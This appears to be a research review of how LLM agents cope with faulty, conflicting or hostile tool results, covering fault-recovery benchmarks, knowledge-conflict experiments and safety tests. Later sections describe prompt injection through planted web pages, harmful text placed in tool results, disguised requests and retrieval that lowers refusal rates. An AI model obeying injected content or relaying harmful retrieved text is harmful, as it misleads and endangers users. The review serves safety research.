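A changed action isn't always a good sign either. A call that returns a corrupted value appears to have succeeded, so an agent that noticed nothing would move on to a different call, and Kraishan's measure would count that as a change of plan. Repeating a call after a timeout is sensible, but the measure counts it as no change.

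Other evidence favors reasoning. In *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the version of Qwen-3.5-35B that reasons first solved 41.9% of tasks with unreliable tools, compared with 37.2% for the other version. But the share of tasks solved doesn't show which version noticed more errors. The Qwen models in *Agents' Overreliance* also repeated fewer false search results when they reasoned at length. For now, the evidence doesn't support choosing or avoiding a reasoning model based on how well it spots bad tool results.

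### Silent and explicit faults in other tests

Four other tests cover both kinds of fault, but they measure whether agents cope with the faults rather than whether they notice them. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on ToolMaze, a set of 400 multi-step tasks in which each fault is either explicit or silent, and either temporary or permanent. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injects faults into simulated scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests seven models on tasks that need only one tool call. ToolBench-X, by Tian and colleagues, tests twelve models on 1,106 tasks, all of which remain solvable despite the fault.

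| Test | Explicit fault | Fault in the content or format | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, temporary fault | 81.4% | 27.7% | Agent took a valid way around the fault |
| Zhu and colleagues, permanent fault | 38.1% | 17.6% | Agent took a valid way around the fault |
| Gupta | 98.75% (timeout), 93.75% (rate limit) | 97.5% (partial result) | Correct end state |
| Zheng and colleagues | 68.8% (mostly explicit) | 45.5% | Correct call and final result |
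| Tian and colleagues | 32.6% (failed execution) | 58.1% (changed format) | Correct final answer or end state |

Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze has the widest gap between recovery from explicit faults and recovery from silent ones. It counts a recovery only if the agent retries the call, takes another route or stops a task that can't be completed, and an agent will rarely do any of these without noticing a problem. In Kraishan's experiment, an agent could miss a corrupted value and still count as recovered. This difference probably explains why silent faults cut recovery by 54 points in ToolMaze but hardly affected it in Kraishan's experiment. The gap in ToolMaze is smaller for permanent faults mainly because agents already did badly when the fault was explicit.

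The silent faults in ToolMaze aren't especially subtle, either. They include physically impossible values, internal contradictions, missing fields and irrelevant replies. The recovery rates in the table also come from runs whose prompt included a warning that tools might fail and an instruction to check whether results made sense. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, 49% after a temporary explicit fault and 5.75% after a temporary silent one. With them, its completion rate after a temporary silent fault rose to 27.75%.

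Larger models did better in ToolMaze, but mostly when the tools worked. Among the six open-weight models (which anyone can download), a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success when the tools worked, but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. Six models from several developers are too few to establish a general rule, and the recovery figure combines explicit and silent faults.

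The exact scores in ToolMaze may not be fully reliable. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which reuses ToolMaze's tasks, reports a flaw in the program that runs the agents. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the program ran only the first but kept them all in the model's history, so the model later believed that all of them had run. The flaw could affect runs with any kind of fault, so it is more likely to have distorted the overall level of the scores than to have created the whole gap.

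*ReliabilityBench* gives only weak support for its apparent finding that silent faults are almost harmless. Each percentage in its row of the table comes from 80 trials, with 79 successes for timeouts, 78 for partial results and 75 for rate limits. Differences of one to four trials can't support a ranking. Like Kraishan, Gupta scores only the end state, such as whether a flight reservation exists under the right name. Faults also affected only some calls, at random, so some trials may have contained none.

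*ToolRobustBench* supports the view that content faults are harder, though the gap it reports overstates how much harder. Success averages 97.9% without faults and 45.5% when the returned content is altered. The 45.5% includes cases where the researchers had removed evidence from the results, and models succeeded in only 14.2% of those. A person who checked 60 of these cases found that the original answer was at least partly recoverable in 68.3% of them, but in only 35% of the most severe ones. Zheng and colleagues still required the original answer, so a model that correctly said the evidence was missing would have failed.

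Each kind of content fault has the same number of cases, so success rates for the other kinds can be calculated from the averages. Excluding the missing-evidence cases, models succeeded on about 56% of cases with altered content. They succeeded on about 61% of cases with corrupted values or competing candidates, the two kinds closest to a silent error. That is not far below the 68.8% for faults in running the tool, which had a stricter test because the model had to classify the failure as well as give the right result. Models correctly judged whether a retry made sense in 94.9% of cases but gave the right final result in only 73.8%, which also suggests that recognising a failure and dealing with it are separate skills.

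In ToolBench-X, agents did better on changed formats than on failed calls. This seems to reverse the pattern, but a changed format still contains the right value, perhaps with a unit added or inside another field, so an agent can find the answer without suspecting anything. The faults also belong to different tasks, which may not be equally hard. An error message doesn't guarantee recovery, either. After the first failed call, agents called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and the models that retried most weren't consistently the most successful.

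Tian and colleagues then tested whether agents fail because they don't know what is wrong or because they run out of attempts. They gave five models 200 of the tasks. When a model failed, it got either a short description of the problem with the tools or ten more rounds without the description. The description raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while the extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, reached 84% with the description and 52% with the extra rounds.

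The researchers conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck, and the size of the difference supports this. But describing the fault may also give the model a hint about how to fix it, so some of the gain could come from help with recovery. They also needed the correct answers to know when a model had failed and should get help. An agent working for a real user has no such signal, and after a silent error it may have no reason to look for a fault.

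## When a tool contradicts what the model knows, which one wins?

Neither source wins consistently. Models usually follow a tool result that is coherent and plausible when nothing else in the conversation contradicts it, even if they could have answered correctly without the tool. They keep their own answer more often when they are sure of it, when the result looks implausible, or when the conversation contains text that supports their answer. Researchers have demonstrated several of these effects by changing one thing at a time. The reasons models defer to tools are less clear, and experiments support only some of the explanations.

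### Finding out what a model knows

To set up a conflict, researchers first have to find out what the model would answer without help. A single answer may be a guess, so Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added several checks in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They asked eight models questions, such as who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, without giving them any evidence. Each model had to give an answer ("Demis Hassabis") and write a supporting background passage. The researchers then chose a rival answer of the same type ("Jeff Dean") and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it.

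Another model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers reviewed 200 examples by hand and found this check 99% accurate. They then showed each model its own background passage and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, because the model's first answer can't have been firm. On PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions such as who produced a certain film, models changed between 2.3% and 16.6% of their answers at this stage.

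These checks show that an answer is stable but not that it is right. GPT-4 got 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrong at the first step, and its wrong answers stayed in the experiment if they passed the checks. The experiment therefore measures how often a model sticks to its own answer, right or wrong. Xie and colleagues call this the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

Here $f_m$ is the number of times the model chose its own earlier answer and $f_c$ is the number of times it chose the rival one. The model could also choose "uncertain", but the ratio leaves those answers out.

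### Swapped names and coherent passages

Earlier experiments usually created a conflict by swapping a name in a true passage. In one example, the altered text calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. When Xie and colleagues gave models passages like this, the models often kept their own answer, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. They switched much more readily when ChatGPT had written the whole passage to support the conflicting answer. One of these passages names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a government website and a royal palace as proof.

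Xie and colleagues suggest that swapping a name in a passage fails to change a model's answer because the rest of the passage still points to the original name. If so, earlier studies found that models keep to what they learned in training partly because the test passages were unconvincing.

The researchers also mixed passages for and against the model's own answer. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA for four of the eight models.

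| Passages shown | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% | 21.6% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 62.9% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% | 72.9% |
| 2 for, none against | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% | 96.0% |

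GPT-4 almost always gave up its answer when both passages contradicted it, but kept it about half the time when a third passage supported it. The very low ratios in the first row may be partly due to the instructions, which guided the models to answer from the evidence.

Xie and colleagues describe the preference for supporting passages as confirmation bias, the psychological term for people's tendency to favour evidence that fits their beliefs. The label is debatable because, if one passage supports each answer, the two roughly cancel out, and a model has a good reason to prefer the answer that its own knowledge supports. ChatGPT didn't show this preference and chose the rival answer in 57% of the cases it decided. The researchers tested no people, so the comparison is only an analogy. Automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on automated aids, might be a closer analogy for following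 a bad tool, but Xie and colleagues don't examine it.

The order of the passages mattered too. Llama2-7B kept its own answer in 33.3% of cases when the passage supporting it came first and in 82.8% when that passage came last. PaLM2 also favoured the later passage, ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one, and order had little effect on GPT-4. The preference for first-listed entries that Ye and colleagues saw in *ToolSword* is therefore not a general rule.

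Even an irrelevant passage can displace what a model knows. When Xie and colleagues showed ChatGPT only one irrelevant passage, it gave the answer it had firmly held in just 9.8% of cases and said it was uncertain in 72.0%. Llama2-7B gave an irrelevant answer in 92.4% of cases. This may help explain why shuffled search results did so much damage in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, even though they didn't support any particular falsehood.

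### Confidence and plausibility

If a test includes only questions that a model already answers correctly, the model can get a perfect score by ignoring all evidence. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) avoids this by also counting cases in which the document is right and the model's own answer is wrong. Its 1,294 questions cover subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news. Six models answered each question first without a document, then with one that contained either the right answer or an altered one. The alterations ranged from slight to absurd.

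| Model | Followed a wrong document although its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer although the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models made the first mistake much more often than the second. Wu and colleagues call the two tendencies context bias and prior bias. (Their text gives Claude Opus half the rates in the table, apparently because it averages over both kinds of case.)

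One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It corrected itself when a document gave 30 mg, but it also accepted a false 45 mg. When the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. GPT-4o seems to have rejected 300 mg because it looked implausible, which protects against large errors but not against a dose that is 50% too high.

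Across the whole test, models followed documents less often as the altered value moved further from the truth. Wu and colleagues set the size of each error themselves, so this is causal evidence that plausibility matters. Models also followed documents less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer, but this is only a correlation, because questions that a model answers confidently may differ in other ways.

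Other experiments support the same conclusion, though. GPT-4 kept its own answer in about 80% of cases on the best-known subjects in PopQA, even when it saw a passage contradicting that answer alongside one supporting it. In the code executor test by Yang and colleagues, agents adopted fewer wrong results for addition and remainders than for powers and logarithms, which are harder to check without a tool.

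*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with a simpler conflict, in which the prompt states something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks for the fact. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the rate of memorized answers (1 would be a perfect match). Differences in trust don't explain all of this, since the smallest models didn't know some of the facts. But the correlation was still 0.48 for capital cities, which all but the smallest models know well.

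Fouilhé and colleagues also confirmed that coherent text is more persuasive. When they replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage, the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. Rewording the question alone changed how often one model gave the memorized answer by as much as 95 percentage points, so it could be misleading to describe any model as simply keeping its memorized answer or deferring to the text.

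Whether a conflict does harm also depends on the task. *Task Matters* compares tasks that call for different sources.

*Task Matters* (2025) found that passages contradicting a model's knowledge lowered performance on every kind of task that required knowledge. Models drew on their own knowledge even when the task was to follow the passage. The passage also affected their answers when the task was to use only their own knowledge, though less plausible passages lowered performance less.

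### How often do tools and models disagree?

The experiments above, apart from the code executor test, put the evidence directly into the prompt. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, looked at tools themselves. They define a tool-memory conflict as

$$f(q) \neq f(q; \mathcal{T})$$

where $f(q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ without tools and $f(q; \mathcal{T})$ is its answer with a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$. Each model answered every question twice, once with an instruction to use only its internal memory and once with an instruction to use only external tools. The researchers excluded answers that broke these instructions. They planted no errors.

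The questions came from five public tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). All figures in the table are shares of all questions. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures by adding the questions on which both answers were right.

| Model | Conflict | Only tool answer right | Only memory answer right | Neither right | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with tools |
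|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 75.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 73.9% | 70.6% |
| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 24.9% | 53.2% | 39.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% | 54.5% | 26.7% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 11.9% |

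The mean conflict rate is 39.9%, although the paper's text gives 49.8%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that conflicts become much rarer at around 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). But QwQ, with 32 billion, had far more conflicts than Watt, with 8 billion, so size can't be the whole explanation.

When GPT-4o's two answers differed, the tool answer was right more than twice as often as the memory answer. For QwQ, the memory answer was right about six times as often as the tool answer. This doesn't show that QwQ had worse tools, because the model has to choose a tool, write the request and interpret the result before giving its tool answer, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps. Cheng and colleagues list incorrect tool use as a cause of conflict.

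The accuracy figures suggest that many of the conflicts in the weaker models arose because the models misused their tools. Groq-Llama-3 answered 48.8% of the questions correctly from memory but only 11.9% with tools. Conflicts were also most frequent in arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, where a calculator or a program should be most reliable. To tell whether the tool or the model's use of it was at fault, the researchers would have to score the raw tool results as well as the final answers.

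Chance probably adds to the conflict rates too, because a model can give two different answers to the same hard question without any tool, particularly if it is guessing. Comparing two memory-only runs would show how much disagreement to expect without tools, but the paper reports no such comparison. The conflict rate therefore measures how much a model's answers change when it has to use tools, not how often tools contradict what it knows.

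### Tool bias and memory bias

When Cheng and colleagues found a conflict, they asked the model to settle it so they could measure two kinds of mistake. Tool bias is how often the final answer follows the tool when the tool was wrong and memory was right. Memory bias is how often it follows memory when memory was wrong and the tool was right.

The formulas printed in the paper don't express this. Each one lists the event it is supposed to measure among its own conditions, as if asking how often it rains on days when it rains, so both always equal 1. Cheng and colleagues state that they follow *ClashEval*, whose formulas keep the final answer separate from the conditions. Applied to tools, with $a$ for the final answer, $a_T$ for the tool answer and $a_M$ for the memory answer, these become:

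$$\text{tool bias} = \Pr(a = a_T \mid a_T \text{ wrong},\ a_M \text{ right})$$

$$\text{memory bias} = \Pr(a = a_M \mid a_M \text{ wrong},\ a_T \text{ right})$$

The reported values don't seem to fit these definitions either. For GPT-4o, tool bias is 41.7% and memory bias is 41.9%. They add up to 83.6%, exactly the share of questions on which GPT-4o's two answers agreed. The sum also matches exactly for five of the other six models, and is off by 0.2 points for the sixth. There is no reason to expect two error rates measured on separate sets of conflicts to add up to the share of questions without a conflict.

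The figures may instead split up an overall score, since the paper's text also treats the share of questions without a conflict as accuracy. Either way, they can't support the conclusion that large models rely equally on tools and memory while small ones almost never defer to tools. *ClashEval* measures the imbalance more reliably, but it tested older models and used documents in a prompt.

A tool result normally joins the conversation that the model continues from, so the model can use it through attention, the part of a language model that lets it draw on earlier text when it produces the next word. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for models that solve mathematics problems with code. The arrangement weakens Cheng and colleagues' further argument that tool results differ in kind from other text because they "bypass the attention mechanism unless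 explicitly reintroduced".

The exception "unless explicitly reintroduced" therefore covers nearly every case of interest. A result that never returns to the conversation can't influence the answer, so it can't override what the model knows. Models may still treat tool results differently from other text, but any difference must come from how they respond to the text or its labels.

### When models ignore a correct result

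Xu and colleagues found that models can also rely too little on their tools. They used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions by models trained to combine reasoning with code. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the program's output. In over half of these cases, the model followed its own reasoning.

One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. With $u = x^2$, the squared distance is

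$$u + \left(\tfrac{u}{2} - 9\right)^2 = \tfrac{u^2}{4} - 8u + 81$$

which is smallest at $u = 16$, where it equals 17. The program returned 17, but the model had arrived at 18 by reasoning and gave 18 as its answer. Xu and colleagues call this "Tool Ignored". It accounted for at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four sets of problems.

These percentages cover only wrong solutions, so they don't show how often ignoring the program helped. The model writes the program itself and may write it badly, and then it should reject the output.

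The result seems to conflict with the code executor test by Yang and colleagues, in which agents often adopted wrong numbers, but a difference between the tasks may explain this. Yang and colleagues asked for the value of a single expression, so an agent could run the code without first working out an answer. The models in *When to Trust Tools?* reason at length about competition problems and may already have written down an answer when they receive the program's output. That answer could have the same effect as the supporting passages in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. No experiment has yet tested this by having the same model write down an answer either before or after it sees the tool result.

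### Does training make models defer?

Models learn to use tools largely from examples of successful tool use, and developers often reward answers that draw on the supplied text. A model trained this way might learn to follow tool results without learning when to reject them. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

In the closest test, Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training made the Qwen3 models give the memorized answer 12.7 percentage points less often on average. It made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 give the memorized answer 20.9 points more often, and the Reasoning versions 5.0 points less often.

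Each pair starts from the same base model, so the comparison is good evidence that post-training can change which source a model follows. But post-training combines many kinds of examples and rewards, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding grounded answers. Qwen3 and Ministral-3 Instruct also showed opposite results, so post-training doesn't always make models more deferential.

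Models may also reason less carefully when they can hand work to a tool. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), models with a code interpreter made fewer arithmetic errors than the same kind of models without one, but they made more logical errors and unjustified assumptions, and produced fewer error-free solutions. A model that has done less of the reasoning itself has less to compare a tool result with. However, the paper relies on GPT-5 to identify the errors, and this analysis doesn't test whether models follow wrong tool results.

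### Format, position and source

The factor with the strongest causal evidence is how information appears in the conversation. Xie and colleagues changed the order of the same passages, and some models changed their answers. The code executor test by Yang and colleagues also suggests that format matters, because agents adopted far fewer wrong numbers from the user than from the code executor.

Even irrelevant text can change how often a model repeats a false statement. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question, the rate at which Pythia-2.8B gave the false answer rose from 29% to 93%. The same kind of filler lowered the rate in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, by up to 38.8 percentage points. The effect of format on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

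The label on a source can also affect which claim a model accepts. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting statements from sources invented so that the reputation of real organisations wouldn't affect the result. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. This suggests that agents searching the web may be misled when many pages copy a single false claim. The experiment only compared documents with each other, so it doesn't show whether a trusted label would also override what a model knows.

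### Does searching make models overconfident?

Search might also make a model too sure of its answer. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Dichotomy* with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. They compared the model without a tool, with a tool, and with a tool it had been trained to use through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The tool was search for fact questions and a code interpreter for mathematics problems. For the questions that all three versions got wrong, the researchers averaged each version's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

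| Question set | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues think this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. A model might then trust its answer just because it has searched.

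They discuss this mechanism but don't test it. The tools were also used for different kinds of questions, so the difference between facts and mathematics may partly explain the contrast. Giving the model a search tool that reports when it has found nothing relevant could separate these two explanations.

The experiment measures how sure the model is of its final answer, and that confidence may rise because the model has already accepted what it found. It doesn't show that higher confidence makes a model follow a tool. Lower confidence doesn't guarantee resistance either, since the agents tested by Yang and colleagues often adopted wrong numbers from the code executor.

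### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. In studying this kind of conflict, they concentrate on attention heads, small components that each pass information from one part of the text to another. If changing a head changes which answer the model gives, that head plays a causal role.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can support the model's own knowledge in one case and the prompt in another, although earlier researchers had labelled some heads "memory heads" and others "context heads". The team switched off heads in the small model Gemma-2b and measured how the probability of each answer changed. They identified the four heads whose removal most favoured the prompt's answer when a single sentence in the prompt contradicted the model's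 knowledge. When a coherent paragraph contradicted it instead, removing two of those four heads favoured the model's own answer.

The effects of changing several components didn't simply add up, either. With a coherent false paragraph in the prompt, Gemma-2b gave the memorized answer a probability of 0.03. Changing the single most useful component raised this to 0.12, and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier changes alter the input to later components, which then behave differently. They got better results by running the model twice, saving the output of selected heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of it in the second.

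*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports a similar experiment with LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes both images and text, using pictures that contradict common knowledge. Strengthening the attention heads associated with factual knowledge and weakening those associated with the picture raised factual accuracy to 74%, while doing the reverse lowered it to 16%. The researchers also changed 100 randomly chosen heads as a control.

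A model may sometimes copy a claim without weighing it against what it knows. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) examines prompts that contain a false statement about the capital of Germany and then ask for the capital of Nigeria. The statement doesn't conflict with anything the model needs for its answer, so any effect it has on the answer must come from its presence in the prompt. The paper calls this effect contextual entrainment and traces it to a set of attention heads. If something similar happens with tool results, a model could repeat a wrong value without having judged the tool more reliable than its own knowledge.

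These experiments give causal evidence about how a model arrives at one answer rather than another, but they use short prompts or pictures, mostly small models, and no tool calls. Yang and colleagues tested a closer case by changing internal activations in agents that use tools. The effect depended on the model and on the strength of the change, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that the same component can favour different sources in different circumstances.

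## Do models pass on harmful text that tools return?

Models often pass on harmful text that tools return, though how often depends heavily on the model. In 2024, nine models passed on about nine in ten of the harmful texts that researchers placed in tool results. In a more recent test, search agents gave unsafe answers between 4.6% and 90.5% of the time when their search results included one bad web page. Reading web pages can also make a model more likely to answer a harmful request, even when the pages argue against the harm. In those cases, the harmful details often come from the model rather than the pages.

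### An early test and its control

Ye and colleagues gave the 55 harmful texts from *ToolSword* to the nine models from their false-result test. On average, 90.71% of the models' outputs were unsafe. GPT-4 failed every case, while people failed none.

The researchers also asked the models directly, without tools, to print the same texts. The models complied in 74.55% to 100% of cases, or 92.3% on average, so most of the problem doesn't depend on tools. GPT-4 printed 48 of the 55 texts on request but passed on all 55 when a tool returned them.

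Ye and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which focuses on teaching models to refuse harmful requests. A request to print some sentences doesn't ask for help with a crime, even if one of the sentences describes a crime. The control fits this explanation, but it doesn't support the researchers' stronger claim that models can't recognise the texts as unsafe. A model could print a text that it recognises as unsafe, and the researchers didn't ask the models in the control whether the texts were unsafe.

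The best score in the tool test is misleading too. ChatGLM-3-6B had the lowest unsafe rate, 65.45% (36 of 55 cases). In 15 of the other cases it stopped writing after the tool result arrived, and in three it said only that the call had succeeded. It recognised the danger in one case (1.82%). It therefore failed in 36 of the 37 cases in which it responded to the content. Ye and colleagues attribute its apparent safety to its limited ability to use tools.

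### One bad page among real ones

A search agent usually reads several pages at once, and most of them are harmless. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often search returns poor pages that nobody planted. They ran 1,000 everyday queries through Google and had GPT-4.1 judge 8,933 of the top results. The model classed 380 of them (4.3%) as probable content farms, which are sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic.

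The researchers then had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search. Its answer changed in 46 cases, mostly towards accepting a risky treatment. Some of these answers might also have changed on a second run without search, so the comparison doesn't show which changes search caused.

For the main test, a language model generated 300 cases in which a user asks an ordinary question. The agent gets real search results, five per search by default, plus one unreliable page that another model wrote for the test. Each of five risks has 60 cases: harmful output, misinformation, bias, product promotion and prompt injection. In one harmful-output case, the user wants a recipe for a homemade garden pesticide, so an agent that follows the unreliable page could give dangerous advice.

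Each case specifies the bad outcome that the page could cause, and another model used a checklist to judge whether the agent's answer contained that outcome. Two people checked 200 of these judgments, and both agreed with the model on 190.

Dong and colleagues tested 17 models, though not every model in every design. The three designs were:

- a search workflow, in which software searches for the user's exact question and hands the results to the model
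- tool calling, in which the model writes its own queries and can search up to three times
- deep research, in which the agent splits the question into parts, searches for each, reviews what it has found and may search again

The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini gave an unsafe answer in each design.

| Design | Harmful output | Misinformation | Prompt injection | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
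| Search workflow | 87.9% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Tool calling | 75.6% | 90.6% | 79.4% | 77.8% |
| Deep research | 60.6% | 77.2% | 9.4% | 57.4% |

Deep research helped with every risk, but the gain for harmful output was smaller than the overall gain. Much of the overall improvement came from prompt injection, where the rate fell to 9.4%.

The choice of model mattered even more. On average, models gave unsafe answers in 63.1% of trials with the search workflow and 49.3% with tool calling, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 4.6% of trials with tool calling. Models that reason before answering generally gave fewer unsafe answers.

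The advantage of deep research seems to come largely from searching more. When GPT-4.1-mini could stop searching early, its unsafe rate with tool calling stayed near 74% whether the limit was three, six or nine searches. When it had to use every search, the rate fell to 49.9% with three searches, 43.7% with six and 36.7% with nine. Deep research with nine forced searches had a higher unsafe rate, 46.2%, than tool calling with nine.

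But the bad page appeared only in the first search, so later searches added only real pages. When the researchers moved it to the last of three searches, the unsafe rate rose. More searching probably helps only if the later results are better than the first.

These rates describe questions on which at least one model was already vulnerable, so they don't show how often search agents give harmful answers in everyday use. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if Qwen3-8B gave the unsafe answer with the bad page and avoided it without the page. For harmful output, 60 of 867 candidate cases (6.9%) passed this filter. The filter removes cases in which the page could never have caused harm, but it also removes cases that a small model handled well.

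Other choices made the test easier. The bad page came last in the list, and the researchers didn't ask for it to be persuasive. When they asked for a more persuasive page, the unsafe rate rose.

Users may not notice that an answer is unsafe. In the tool-calling design, another model rated the answers' helpfulness at 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page and 91.4 without it. The rating measures how useful an answer seems, not whether it is correct.

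Dong and colleagues also studied why GPT-5-mini did better than most models. They collected summaries of its reasoning in 842 trials and had another model label them. GPT-5-mini gave an unsafe answer in 14.8% of the trials in which it discussed the credibility of its sources, compared with 34.6% of the others. But the unsafe rate was higher with a warning against the bad page (19.1%) than without one (13.7%).

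The counts in a third comparison add up to 274 unsafe answers, while the other two comparisons give 150 for the same number of trials. Going by the printed counts, GPT-5-mini nearly always gave an unsafe answer when it didn't reflect on the search results. But two of those counts may be swapped, and correcting them would remove this effect.

The newest models in this test date from late 2025. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested 13 models on manipulated web content and also found that the choice of model mattered most. It reports that an agent's answer can drift towards the manipulated content even when the manipulation appears to have failed, and that an agent can refuse too much. A simple success rate for the manipulation does not measure either problem.

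### Does retrieval weaken refusals?

In the search tests above, the user asks for something harmless. If a user asks for something harmful, a search tool could supply the answer and could also change whether the model refuses.

Ye and colleagues found early signs of this. With one method of disguising harmful requests, GPT-3.5 failed to refuse 12.73% of them in ordinary conversation and 100% when it had tools. The two figures are not quite comparable, because with tools the researchers counted a matching tool call as a failure even if the model had not yet written an answer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) points out that a tool call can be an appropriate response to a harmful request, for example when its purpose is moderation, so it measures harmful answers after the tool returns a page.

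In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared whole answers from GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They tested the models first without retrieval (fetching documents to answer from) and then as agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. They also tested versions of the open models with the internal mechanism for refusing removed. The table gives refusal rates for SafeArena, one of two sets of harmful requests. Agno and AutoGen are software frameworks for building agents.

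| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web search (Agno) | Web search (AutoGen) | No retrieval, refusal mechanism removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 72% | 10% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| Gemma3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 57% | 24% |
| Mistral0.3-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 47% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 63% | – |

The models refused an average of 84% of requests without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia and 60% to 61% with web search. Refusals were thus only 2 to 3 points lower with web search than with Wikipedia. On the other set of harmful requests, refusals fell from at least 95% for every model to between 55% and 89%.

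Safety scores fell along with refusal rates. On a scale from 1 to 5, the SafeArena average fell from 4.5 without retrieval to 4.0 with Wikipedia and 3.8 with web search. A drop in refusals alone wouldn't show an increase in harm, because an agent may answer a harmful request with harmless advice.

Yu and colleagues say that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than models altered to remove their refusals. Some of their bias results support this. On the two sets of harmful requests, however, no agent refused less often than the altered version of the same model. Adding safety instructions usually raised the agents' refusal rates, but often not to the models' rates without retrieval.

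The researchers then varied how LLaMA3.2-3B searched Wikipedia. Retrieving one document made the model refuse less often, and repeated searches that returned up to ten documents each lowered refusals only slightly further. Better search queries, which found far more of the relevant documents in a separate test, didn't make the agent less safe. Retrieval also didn't significantly change the safety of answers to 250 harmless prompts.

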